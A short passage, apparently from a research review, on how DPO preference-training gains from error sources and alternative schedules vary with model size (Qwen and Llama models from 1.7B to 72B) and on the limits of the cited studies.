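The effects may also be smaller in larger models. The difference between the best smaller source and the model's own failures shrank from 5.8 points at 7B to 2.5 at 32B and 72B. Controlled DPO's alternative schedules gained 2 to 10 points on Llama3-8B, less than on Qwen3-1.7B, although the learning rates differed too. The balance can still matter in large models, since Pang and colleagues' 11-point gain from extra weight on chosen solutions came from a 70B model. However, Wang and colleagues tested DPO schedules only on models up to 8B, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues used only Qwen models, which were already strong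 at mathematics. A model with weaker prior knowledge would have fewer correct alternatives when training suppresses its mistakes.
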